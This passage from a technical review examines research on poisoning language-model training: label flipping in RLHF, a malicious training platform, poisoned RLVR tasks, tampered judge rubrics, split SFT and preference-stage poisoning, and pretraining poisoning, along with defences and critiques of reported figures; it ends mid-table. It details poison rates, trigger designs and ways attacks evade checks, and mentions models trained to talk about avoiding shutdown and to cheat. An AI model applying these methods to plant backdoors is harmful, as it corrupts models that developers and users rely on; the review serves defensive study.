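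Finally, the researchers replaced the keyword with nine biases that were more worrying, including sexism, militarism, promotion of Tesla or Nike, and talk of avoiding shutdown. Best-of-N sampling made all nine more common. The researchers had trained the model to write sentences about avoiding shutdown. The result shows that selection can favour such talk, but it is little evidence of whether a model would act to avoid being shut down.

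### Looking for two kinds of answer

The tampered model's answers to a triggered prompt fall into two groups, biased answers with high scores and unbiased answers with low scores. Hahm and colleagues used this split to design a test that doesn't require knowing the bias in advance.

For each of 200 prompts, they sampled 512 answers, ran each answer through Qwen2.5, and recorded the model's internal state at the last token as a long list of numbers. They split the answers into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. Using 256 of the answers, they fitted a linear discriminant, a weighted sum of the numbers that separates higher-scoring from lower-scoring answers as well as possible. They then applied it to the other 256, which gave one value per answer. If these values form two humps when plotted, the answers are probably of two distinct kinds. The dip test, a standard statistical test,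 checks whether there is more than one hump.

The test flagged 50 of the 200 prompts for the tampered model and only 2 for a model trained on Anthropic's ordinary data, a clear difference. It was much worse at finding the prompts with the trigger. It caught 56% of them, and 56% of the prompts it flagged did not contain the trigger. Hahm and colleagues call this second figure the false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of prompts without the trigger that a test flags, which here is about 17% (roughly 28 of 161).

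Some of these false alarms are understandable, because the tampered model also gave both kinds of answer to some prompts without the trigger. In other cases all 512 answers were unbiased, and the test probably picked up ordinary differences in quality.

Hahm and colleagues also suggest that the test could reveal the trigger, since "can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. It appeared 28 times, but "of the" appeared 27 times and "in the" 26. To identify the trigger, a developer who didn't already know it would need to compare these counts with those in the unflagged prompts.

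The test would work best before the preference stage, because once PPO has pushed the bias rate to 1.00, there is no second group to find. It also takes a lot of compute, since 200 prompts require more than 100,000 sampled answers.

### Repairs and their cost

One possible repair is to repeat the whole RLHF process several times, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers and retraining the reward model. This helps keep the reward model's scores reliable as the policy drifts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that most of the benefit came in the first three rounds.

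Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds, adding pairs from 2,560 new prompts each time and restarting from the original tampered model. In the second and third rounds, the bias rate rose much as it had in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth, and in the fifth the increase was largely suppressed. However, answer quality also improved more slowly in that round.

The new pairs diluted the bias but provided almost no examples against it. After the first round, nearly all of the policy's answers contained the keyword, so in most new pairs both answers had it and the label gave no information about it. Pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased fell from 41% of the dataset to 17%, though their number rose from about 2,100 to 2,600. Pairs in which only the rejected answer was biased, which could have taught the reward model to score the keyword lower, remained almost absent.

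Hahm and colleagues also tried three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist misleading patterns. The first, InfoRM (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compresses each answer into a representation that should keep only the information that helps predict the label. It held up well in its designers' tests, even with 25% of the labels wrong. But in the tampered data the keyword helps predict the label, so InfoRM's training favors keeping it.

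*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models and averages their parameters. This reduces errors that differ from model to model, but in this case all the models learn the same error from the same biased pairs, so averaging doesn't remove it.

The third method, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), adds training pairs in which an answer to the right prompt is labeled better than an answer to a different prompt. A keyword that appears in many good answers then also appears in many irrelevant, rejected ones. In the tampered data, this reduced the imbalance to 10.32% of pairs with only the chosen answer biased and 4.11% with only the rejected one biased. But Liu and colleagues also prove that if quality and a superficial feature always go together, ordinary reward-model training can't determine which one the raters cared about. Their experiment was easier because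 they tested the reward model on answers with a stock phrase added at random, regardless of quality.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the keyword when the content was similar, followed by the PPO results. The win rate is measured against the tampered model's original answers.

| Reward model | Preferred the keyword | Highest bias rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.59 | 0.64 |
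| WARM | 96.8% | 1.00 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.67 | 0.70 |

InfoRM and RRM limited the bias, but the answers improved much less than with WARM. InfoRM favored the keyword more than the standard reward model did (87.0% against 76.9%), so its lower bias rate probably reflects weaker training overall. With best-of-N sampling, none of the three methods helped, and bias and quality rose together.

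Part of this trade-off comes from the experiment's design. Hahm and colleagues had trained the model to write good answers with the keyword and harmful ones without it, so it produced few good answers without the keyword for a better reward model to pick out. A model that sometimes gave good answers without the keyword would probably be easier to repair.

A later version of InfoRM, described in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), detects when a policy is exploiting the reward model by looking for answers unlike those of the SFT model. It might not detect alignment tampering, because the biased answers come from the SFT model.

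The project page for *Alignment Tampering* concludes that developers need to separate quality from bias when they generate the answers, label them or train on them. This is fairly simple if they know the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add an unwanted feature, such as vagueness or needless length, and trained reward models to prefer the originals. The reward models' disagreement with human judges, averaged over five features, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Developers couldn't use this method against an unknown bias because they wouldn't know which feature to add.

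### Could the link arise by accident?

The experiment's main limitation is that Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the model to combine the keyword with quality. They say it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training.

Links of this kind occur in real preference data, but the known ones are much weaker than any tested in the experiments. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a popular public collection. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Even in the model that Hahm and colleagues describe as having a weak link, the biased answer won 97% of the pairs in which only one answer was biased. Comparing the best and worst of four answers exaggerates such differences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

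OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accident that resembles the keyword experiment. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. OpenAI traced this to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers with these words higher than other answers to the same problem. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the personality, but they contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

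The habit also spread to answers given without the personality, much as the keyword spread to prompts without the trigger. Some of the models' answers that mentioned goblins then entered the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

The goblin case shows that a model's own outputs can carry an accidental bias from one round of training into the next. It is not a clear case of alignment tampering, because the fault began with a reward for style, and OpenAI has not shown that the answers with goblins were otherwise better. People noticed the goblins because the word is odd. A growing preference for a particular brand or political opinion would be harder to spot.

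## Tampered training software and reward functions

In the cases so far, the training software worked correctly, and the problem was in the labels, votes or answers that went into it. Software can also spoil training on good data. This happened by accident during the work for OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which included some of the earliest preference training on a language model.

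OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising their code. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, so the text stayed fluent. In effect, training maximised $-r-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the policy learned to write the lowest-scoring text that still read like ordinary English. The raters had correctly followed OpenAI's instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem after it ended.

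### A platform that flips the labels itself

Few developers write their own preference-training software. TRL, an open-source library, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) asked what such a tool could do if its author were malicious, or if someone had altered an open-source version.

In one scenario, a user who wants a language model to produce less hate speech gives the platform the model and a set of preference pairs. The platform runs every pair through a classifier that detects hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age. If the classifier flags no pairs, the platform trains on the original data. If it flags some, the platform swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the flagged pairs, trains a reward model on this altered copy of the data, and uses that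 reward model to train the language model with PPO.

Entezami and Naseh tested this on 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's data, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to the classifier. The weakest attack flipped a quarter of those, or about 390 pairs (6% of the whole dataset). The attacks used no trigger word, because the attacker wanted to change the model's behaviour on the whole subject.

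Under the reward-gap formula, if honest raters favour the better answer 75% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels on a subject shrinks the gap there from 1.10 to 0.51. Flipping all of them changes it to −1.10. The weakest attack should therefore reduce the reward model's penalty for hate speech, and the strongest should turn that penalty into a reward.

The table gives the accuracy of two small reward models on Anthropic's ordinary test pairs.

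| Share of hate-speech pairs flipped | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

A user with no clean reward model for comparison would have little reason to find a score of 64% or 66% suspicious. But on a separate set of 1,284 texts related to hate speech, the attacked reward models generally gave higher scores than the clean models.

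Entezami and Naseh then trained three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, and had a clean reward model score their answers. Even the weakest attack shifted the scores. They tended to fall, especially when the platform had flipped every hate-speech pair, though the pattern varied with model size. Entezami and Naseh only plotted the scores and did not count hateful answers or ask people to read the answers, so the experiment shows that the policies moved away from what the user wanted, but not how much hate speech they wrote. The models were also tiny by current standards.

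The user could hold back some pairs about hate speech and check whether the finished reward model ranks them correctly. This would be more practical than inspecting the data or code. The original dataset would show only correct labels, because the platform alters its own copy. With an open-source tool, the user could read the code, but most people choose such tools to avoid dealing with the details, and a text classifier might look like an ordinary quality filter. Trying the platform on a different task first wouldn't help, because it trains normally on tasks that don't interest the attacker.

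### Malicious code in real training systems

People have put harmful code into real training systems, though the known cases had other aims. *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (TechNode, 2024) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sought about $1.1 million from a former doctoral intern. The company alleged that the intern had tampered with an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 out of anger over resource allocation. According to Marketing-Interactive, the intern denied this and blamed another intern. Social media posts described by Fortune (2024) claimed up to $10 million in damage, while ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected.

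On 30 April 2026 someone published a malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, on the main public index of Python packages. It stole login credentials, according to Security Boulevard's *Backdoored PyTorch Lightning Package Drops Credential Stealer*. Code that comes with a downloaded model can also be malicious. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) examines such code, which runs during fine-tuning even when the user controls the training scripts, the data and the framework. The attack in that study is meant to steal the user's private data. Code that can read the training data could probably alter it too, but neither report describes a change to a model's preferences.

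### Rewards that need no human labels

One way to avoid tampered labels is to use none, as when GRPO takes its rewards from a fixed rule that checks each answer. From the rewards $r_i$ of a group of answers to the same prompt, the algorithm computes an advantage for each answer,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. When Sanderson and colleagues call this robust to poisoned preferences, they assume that one developer runs the training on trusted computers. They mention other work in which untrusted machines that contributed answers did manage to poison GRPO.

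In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule checks the model's answers to determine the reward. They altered the tasks but left the computers and the checking rule intact. Each poisoned task contained a trigger, a problem with a checkable answer and a harmful request. The wording steered the policy towards solving the problem only if it also complied with the request, so when it refused, it left the problem unsolved and received no reward. The rule checked only the solution, as designed, and therefore rewarded harmful answers.

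Suppose the policy tries a poisoned task eight times, refuses seven times and complies once, with the correct solution. The harmful answer gets a reward of 1 and each refusal gets 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The harmful answer's advantage is then 2.6 and each refusal's is −0.38, so training strongly reinforces the rare harmful answer. If the policy refuses all eight times, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from the task. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the policy has to write some harmful answers itself before training can reinforce them.

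Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones in mathematics, science or programming, so about 2% of the training tasks were poisoned. They used five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to about 14% of harmful requests that included the trigger. After training on the poisoned sets, they did so for 69% on average. Models trained only on the ordinary tasks stayed at about 15%, so the trigger was a weak jailbreak by itself. On ordinary problems, the poisoned models never scored more than half a point below the models trained only on ordinary tasks, and they were about as safe when the trigger was absent.

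Two hundred tasks is far fewer than the 2,100 pairs that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a policy with PPO. Repetition probably explains part of the difference. Guo and colleagues had the policy answer each task eight times in each of five passes, for a total of 8,000 attempts at poisoned tasks. Their models also gave harmful answers fairly readily from the start.

The backdoor was hard to remove. Two backdoor defences cut the attack success rate of a similar backdoor planted through SFT from 79% to below 30%, but left this one at around 60%. Its main weakness is that the trigger is a long set of instructions, which a person reading the training tasks might well notice.

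The two papers are compatible because Sanderson and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter preference labels, while Guo and colleagues consider one who can contribute tasks. A fixed rule protects training from the first attacker but not the second, and developers often take their tasks from public collections. The rule itself may also be faulty. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies checkers that models learn to exploit, for example by padding their answers, and proposes auditing the checker before training.

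### When an AI judge supplies the preferences

Most chatbot requests have no checkable answer, so developers often have an AI judge compare responses using a rubric, a set of written principles. A single rubric can determine thousands of preference labels, so someone can change them all by editing a few sentences.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, tested what an attacker could do by editing only the rubric. Developers usually check a new rubric by comparing the judge's choices with human choices on a benchmark, a standard set of examples, and then use the rubric on other material. The researchers had an AI model rewrite a rubric many times. They kept the versions that did well on the benchmark, then picked the one that made the judge disagree most with people on the other material.

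The judge was Qwen3-14B. In the most extreme case, its agreement with people about which answers were harmless rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% elsewhere. The largest drop for helpfulness was 9.5 points. The same rubrics also misled two other judge models, though often to a lesser degree. In blind comparisons, human reviewers and two AI models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, so careful reading would probably not have stopped the attack.

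The bias carried over when Ding and colleagues used the judge's labels to train Llama 3 8B with DPO. A separate AI judge preferred the resulting answers to those of a model trained with the original rubric only 24% to 43% of the time. One edited harmlessness rubric treated not engaging as the safest option, and the model trained with it refused innocent requests, so a corrupted safety judge can evidently make a model less useful as well as more dangerous.

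Taking a majority vote of three judges barely helped, since all three followed the same rubric. In the most extreme case, voting reduced the loss from 27.9 points to 25.7, and on a second benchmark it didn't reduce the loss at all. Some of the loss can occur without an attacker. When Ding and colleagues tuned the rubric to the benchmark with no hostile aim, agreement elsewhere still fell by 1 to 5 points in three of four comparisons.

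Attackers can also target the judge. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score it gave to an attacker's model. With 10% poisoned, a judge meant to detect toxic prompts passed them 89% of the time.

A judge can pass on tastes unrelated to the answers it compares. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a model write lists of numbers. For each prompt, a copy of the same model, instructed that it loved cats, then supplied the preference by choosing the list whose probability those instructions raised most. After DPO on these pairs, in which a reader would have found nothing about cats, the first model was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Swapping the labels had the opposite effect.

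Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with GRPO in 17 of 46 valid settings. The effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7% and rarely changed the model's answers. The judge's score was also unusual because it was the probability the judge assigned to the text, rather than a rating of its quality. When they switched to a larger judge or one from another model family, they could no longer detect the effect in any setting.

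Developers who use an AI judge need to protect and record its exact model and version, its rubric and any other instructions, and the way they turn its output into a score. If the judge runs on another company's servers, developers can't check its parameters and have to trust that the same version name still refers to the same model.

### What records of a training run can establish

A digital signature on a dataset relies on a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing a single label changes the fingerprint, so developers can use the signature to check whether the file is the one somebody approved. They can also archive the reward code, including a judge's rubric, log the score of every answer, and repeat the run, ideally with software from a different source. The table shows how these measures apply to four of the cases, assuming the repeat run uses the same approved data and rubric.

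| What went wrong | Signed dataset | Archived reward code | Second run on independent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward sign | Still matches | A careful reader could find the error | Gives a different model |
| Labels flipped in the platform's copy | User's file still matches | Looks correct | Gives a different model |
| Poisoned tasks, approved with the rest | Still matches | Looks correct | Plants the backdoor again |
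| Edited rubric | Still matches | Contains the edit, but not its effect | Gives the same bias |

A signature could expose the dishonest platform only if trusted software computed the fingerprint from the data actually used to compute the loss. If the platform did its own checking, it could report the fingerprint of the user's file instead. If the run were repeated on the same platform, the platform would flip the labels again. Repeating a full run takes a lot of compute, and large runs seldom give identical results even when nothing is wrong. Retraining only the reward model takes much less and would be enough to expose this attack.

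Training logs can reveal some of these problems if someone reads them. A plot of the average reward would probably have revealed OpenAI's sign error within hours. The same plot may not reveal a poisoned task, because the rewards earned on it are genuine. In robotics, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor through the simulator in which a robot trains. The attacker neither changes nor sees the rewards, so the reward log would again be accurate.

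Timestamps can at least show what existed before a run began. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* keeps seven experimental plans as timestamped files and logs two rewards at every training step. Another prediction was made before its experiment, but the paper doesn't count it as preregistered because it had no timestamp. A developer who discovers a backdoor months later could use similar records to find out who supplied the poisoned tasks and which other models had trained on them.

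## Small amounts of poison at two training stages

Developers usually test or defend one stage of training at a time. In their June 2026 paper on sequential poisoning, Sanderson and colleagues asked what happens when someone alters a small amount of both the SFT data and the preference data. One attacker with access to both datasets could do this, as could two attackers working together.

They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of Qwen3, the smallest with 1.7 billion. The trigger was an ordinary sentence at the end of the prompt. In the SFT data, they added the trigger to harmful requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they added it to prompts and swapped the labels, as Rando and Tramèr had done.

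They tested each model on 250 harmful prompts and judged the answers fairly leniently, counting even an offer to help as compliance. So they also scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model, which tends to give lower scores to more detailed harmful answers.

The SFT poisoning rate is a share of the 4,500 refusals only, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. The rates for DPO and PPO are shares of the preference pairs.

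### Splitting the poison between SFT and DPO

After SFT with 2% of the refusals poisoned, the backdoored models complied with more than 90% of triggered requests and almost none of the others. Clean preference training then brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models, with either DPO or PPO. When the researchers also poisoned the preference data, the backdoor returned. The table gives the results for Qwen3 1.7B after DPO.

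| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two stages' effects additive. They treat 0.5% plus 1% as the same amount of poison as 1.5% in DPO alone, and conclude that splitting the poison between the stages works better. But these are percentages of different datasets, so adding them does not give the total number of poisoned examples.

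With 42,500 preference pairs, as in Anthropic's harmlessness data, poisoning 1.5% of them would mean altering about 638. The split attack would need 447 altered examples, made up of 425 pairs and 22 SFT examples. It needs fewer altered examples than the 1.5% attack whenever there are more than 4,500 preference pairs. With the same dataset, the attack in the last row of the table would need only about 302 altered examples, even though its 2.5% looks like a larger amount, so its lower success rate is not surprising.

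The advantage of splitting is also hard to measure this close to the maximum, where the difference between 92.8% and 100% is 18 prompts. However, the split attack reached a high success rate earlier in training, which is some further evidence that the SFT poison helped.

### PPO needed poison at both stages

With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs after clean SFT produced almost no harmful answers, and clean PPO suppressed the SFT backdoor. Combining the attacks worked in the larger models. In Llama 3 8B, poisoning 5% of the pairs and only 0.5% of the refusals made the triggered answers score clearly worse than the others, and more SFT poison made them score worse still.

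The exact solution to the RLHF objective suggests why both are needed. If every harmful answer scores $d$ points above every safe one, RLHF multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{d/\beta}$. Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3. If a poisoned reward model has the reversed gap from Rando and Tramèr's attack, $d$ is 1.10 and the odds of a harmful answer rise by a factor of 39. With a clean reward model, they fall by the same factor. The starting probabilities below are invented.

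| Harmful answers to triggered prompts after SFT | After PPO, clean reward model | After PPO, poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (clean SFT) | 0.0003% | 0.4% |
| 50% (poisoned SFT) | 2.5% | 97.5% |

A real PPO run may stop well short of this solution, especially after clean SFT, when the policy writes few harmful answers to reinforce.

The formula doesn't explain why Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combination even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to retain the SFT poison, but they don't test how this would work. They are also slightly inconsistent about the 1.7B model. They describe it as entirely resistant in the text, but name it in the caption of a chart that shows the combined attack largely succeeding. The Llama results don't have this inconsistency.

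An earlier study, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), found a similar dependence between stages. The researchers tried to make an 11-billion-parameter model praise or criticise a named company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees. They poisoned both the SFT and the reward-model data, then trained the model three times on the best of 32 answers to each prompt. The attack worked for 18 of 24 combinations of name and attitude, including every case where the model already gave the wanted kind of answer in more than 5.3% of samples after SFT.

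That threshold makes sense for best-of-32 selection. If 5.3% of answers are of the wanted kind, a set of 32 contains at least one about 82% of the time, compared with only 3% of the time if 0.1% are. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean model already gave the wanted kind of answer more than 5.3% of the time. This is an extrapolation, since the SFT data was poisoned in all 24 cases.

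### Deactivated or erased?

Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage experiments do not really show, as they conclude, that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without erasing it. The backdoor disappeared when clean DPO or PPO followed the poisoned SFT, and it worked in a separate run where the DPO or PPO was also poisoned. That second backdoor had never been through clean preference training, so it may simply have survived.

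Their three-stage experiment comes closer to a test. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned 5% of the preference pairs for the last stage. When they poisoned the SFT data but kept DPO clean, the backdoor largely disappeared during DPO, and the poisoned PPO stage did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted through PPO. The attack was also strong when all three stages contained poison.

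The revival could have failed either because clean DPO erased the backdoor or because the backdoor was dormant and PPO couldn't reinforce harmful answers that the policy never produced. A better test would train the model after clean DPO on a few poisoned SFT examples or preference pairs, which contain the harmful answers, and train a never-poisoned control on the same data. If the previously poisoned model learns the behaviour much faster than the control, some of the backdoor probably remained.

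Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this kind of test on image classifiers. They applied several published repair methods to backdoored classifiers, and all of the methods reduced the attack success rate to a very low level. They then retrained each classifier for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The attack success rate rose again to averages of about 82% and 85% for classifiers repaired by two of the best methods, but stayed low for classifiers that had never been poisoned.

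Attack success rates also stayed low for classifiers repaired with triggered images and their correct labels. So real removal seems possible, but this method requires knowing the trigger. Clean preference data contains no triggered prompts, so it may leave more of the backdoor behind.

The evidence from language models is less clear. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. They measured how often the model changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one when given the hint. They then suppressed the cheating with several methods, including their own, PEARL, which makes the model practise recovering from answers in which it has already begun to cheat. Afterwards, they trained the models further on either more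 examples of cheating or unrelated reasoning problems.

| Method of suppression | After suppression | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The original model already followed the hint 26.1% of the time, although nobody had taught it to cheat. The rise after unrelated training may therefore just be a drift back towards this ordinary weakness, rather than the return of a dormant behaviour.

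The return of cheating after training on more cheating examples is not clear evidence of a hidden remnant either. About 2,000 examples, most of them showing cheating, originally raised the cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. After SFT suppressed the cheating, the same number of examples raised the rate from 5.9% to only 35.5%. If the training settings were comparable, the treated model relearned the behaviour more slowly than the original model had learned it. Min and colleagues saw the opposite, though cheating that a model already does is not very comparable to a backdoor with an invented trigger.

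*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. After defences that prune parts of the network, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after a defence that removes certain directions from the model's parameters. The comparison did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so it is weaker evidence for dormant backdoors than the image-classifier results.

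Researchers can also look for remnants of a backdoor inside the network. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), DPO made GPT-2 less toxic while barely changing any of its parameters. The parts of the network that promoted toxic text were still there, but many tiny changes kept the model from using them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examines four models and argues that a few toxic neurons don't fully explain the effect. Both studies concern toxicity learned from ordinary text, but they make it plausible that DPO could suppress a backdoor and leave much of it in place.

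DPO on clean data doesn't always suppress a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in the pretraining text succeeded on 92.0% of prompts before DPO and 91.3% after it. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 answers showed the backdoor behaviour.

### Two different results for PPO

Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor in a model trained with PPO by poisoning about 5% of the preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues found that the same rate had almost no effect when the SFT data was not poisoned, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

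| | Rando and Tramèr | Sanderson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 |
| Trigger | Invented word | Ordinary sentence |
| Safety examples in SFT | Answers that Anthropic's raters preferred | 4,500 refusals |
| SFT poison | Same altered dataset as for the reward model | Varied separately |
| Main measure | Scores from a clean reward model | Share of requests the model complied with |
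| Test prompts | From the harmlessness data | Kept back from the SFT refusals |

The SFT poison is the obvious explanation. At a rate of 5%, Rando and Tramèr's SFT data contained about 2,100 poisoned answers, compared with 90 in Sanderson and colleagues' main PPO experiments. The apparent attack on the preference stage may therefore have been an attack on both stages. But Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that their attack also works with clean SFT data. They give no figures, so we can't tell how strong the backdoor was in that case or how much poison it needed.

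If the footnote is right, the difference may come from how often each model gave harmful answers after clean SFT. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of outright refusals. Rando and Tramèr used answers that raters had merely preferred to something worse, and PPO with a clean reward model then made their models considerably safer. Their SFT models may therefore have produced enough harmful answers for a poisoned reward model to reinforce.

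This explanation also fits an experiment in which Wang and colleagues swapped labels to make answers longer. They began with a model trained on 52,000 clean instruction examples. Every model sometimes writes long answers, so PPO could reinforce them from the start.

The choice of measure probably matters less. A reward model can detect answers that are somewhat worse but that a reader would not count as compliance. However, Sanderson and colleagues also scored Llama 3's answers with a clean reward model, and the trigger made no visible difference unless both stages were poisoned. The choice of trigger is harder to rule out. Rando and Tramèr's seven triggers were mostly odd strings, and an everyday sentence might be harder for a reward model to distinguish from ordinary text.

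The test prompts could also matter. In Sanderson and colleagues' PPO experiments, they resembled the SFT data, so a backdoor learned from the preference pairs had to carry over to a different kind of request. This favours SFT poison and might also help explain a second disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor worked on unfamiliar prompts after 90 poisoned examples, whereas the backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's models did not generalise after SFT alone, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

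Settling the matter would require training one model with and without SFT poison, keeping everything else fixed and applying both measures. Nobody has yet published that experiment. It would also help to report how often the clean SFT model gives harmful answers before PPO begins. Differences in the PPO settings could matter too. To save computing power, Sanderson and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters.

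### Testing the stages together

A developer might test how much poison each dataset can tolerate by planting a trigger in the SFT data and running clean PPO, then running clean SFT followed by PPO with poisoned preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues' larger models would show no backdoor in either test, but would still fail if the same trigger were in both datasets. The tests could therefore mislead the developer into thinking it safe to accept both datasets from outside suppliers, even if each might contain a little poison, which Sanderson and colleagues call the single-attacker illusion.

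The developer therefore needs a third run with the test trigger in both datasets, continued through to the final model. A small model would make this run cheaper but could give false reassurance, because Qwen3 1.7B resisted the PPO attack that worked on larger models in the same family.

Poison in a preference dataset can reach both training stages, because developers often use the preferred answers as SFT examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this with a collection of 349,000 pairs from Reddit. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs, about 1% of the preference data. The 2,000 planted answers they used for SFT made up 5.1% of the much smaller SFT dataset.

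Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend taking the data for SFT and the reward model from different sources, or at least taking the reward model's data from a trusted source. In a simulation, a clean reward model rarely picked the planted answers unless they already made up most of those available.

Separate sources also make it less likely that both datasets contain the same trigger. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 1% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs used to train Llama 3 8B, with a different trigger in each. The average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Using both triggers was about as harmful as using the DPO trigger alone. With PPO and 3% of the pairs poisoned, neither trigger had much effect. Two attackers working independently are therefore less dangerous than one who can reach both datasets, although poisoning the DPO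 pairs alone was still very effective in this experiment.

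## A poisoned pretraining corpus compared with a poisoned preference stage

To poison the preference stage, an attacker needs at least a rater's job or an account with a feedback button. Pretraining text is easier to reach, since most of it comes from the open web, where anyone can write. But an attacker who plants text there can't control the developer's later training on SFT and preference data, which may erase whatever the model learned from that text.

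### From a web page into the corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment planted on a random web page would end up in a training corpus. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large public web crawl. They then replaced real comments with poisoned text in saved copies of pages, so nothing went onto the live web. The step that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the usual filters for junk, language and quality. Multiplying these three figures gives a chance of about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

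Graf and colleagues consider the attack feasible with automated posting, although their estimate doesn't seem to allow for moderators. They also point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of a recent open corpus. That comparison makes the attack look bigger than it is, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and the rest of each page would be clean.

### What survived SFT and DPO

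Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether pretraining poison survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In each poisoned corpus, 0.1% of the tokens (100 million) came from documents written to plant one of four behaviours, most of which had a trigger. The models then went through SFT and DPO on clean conversations, including Anthropic's preference data.

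| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
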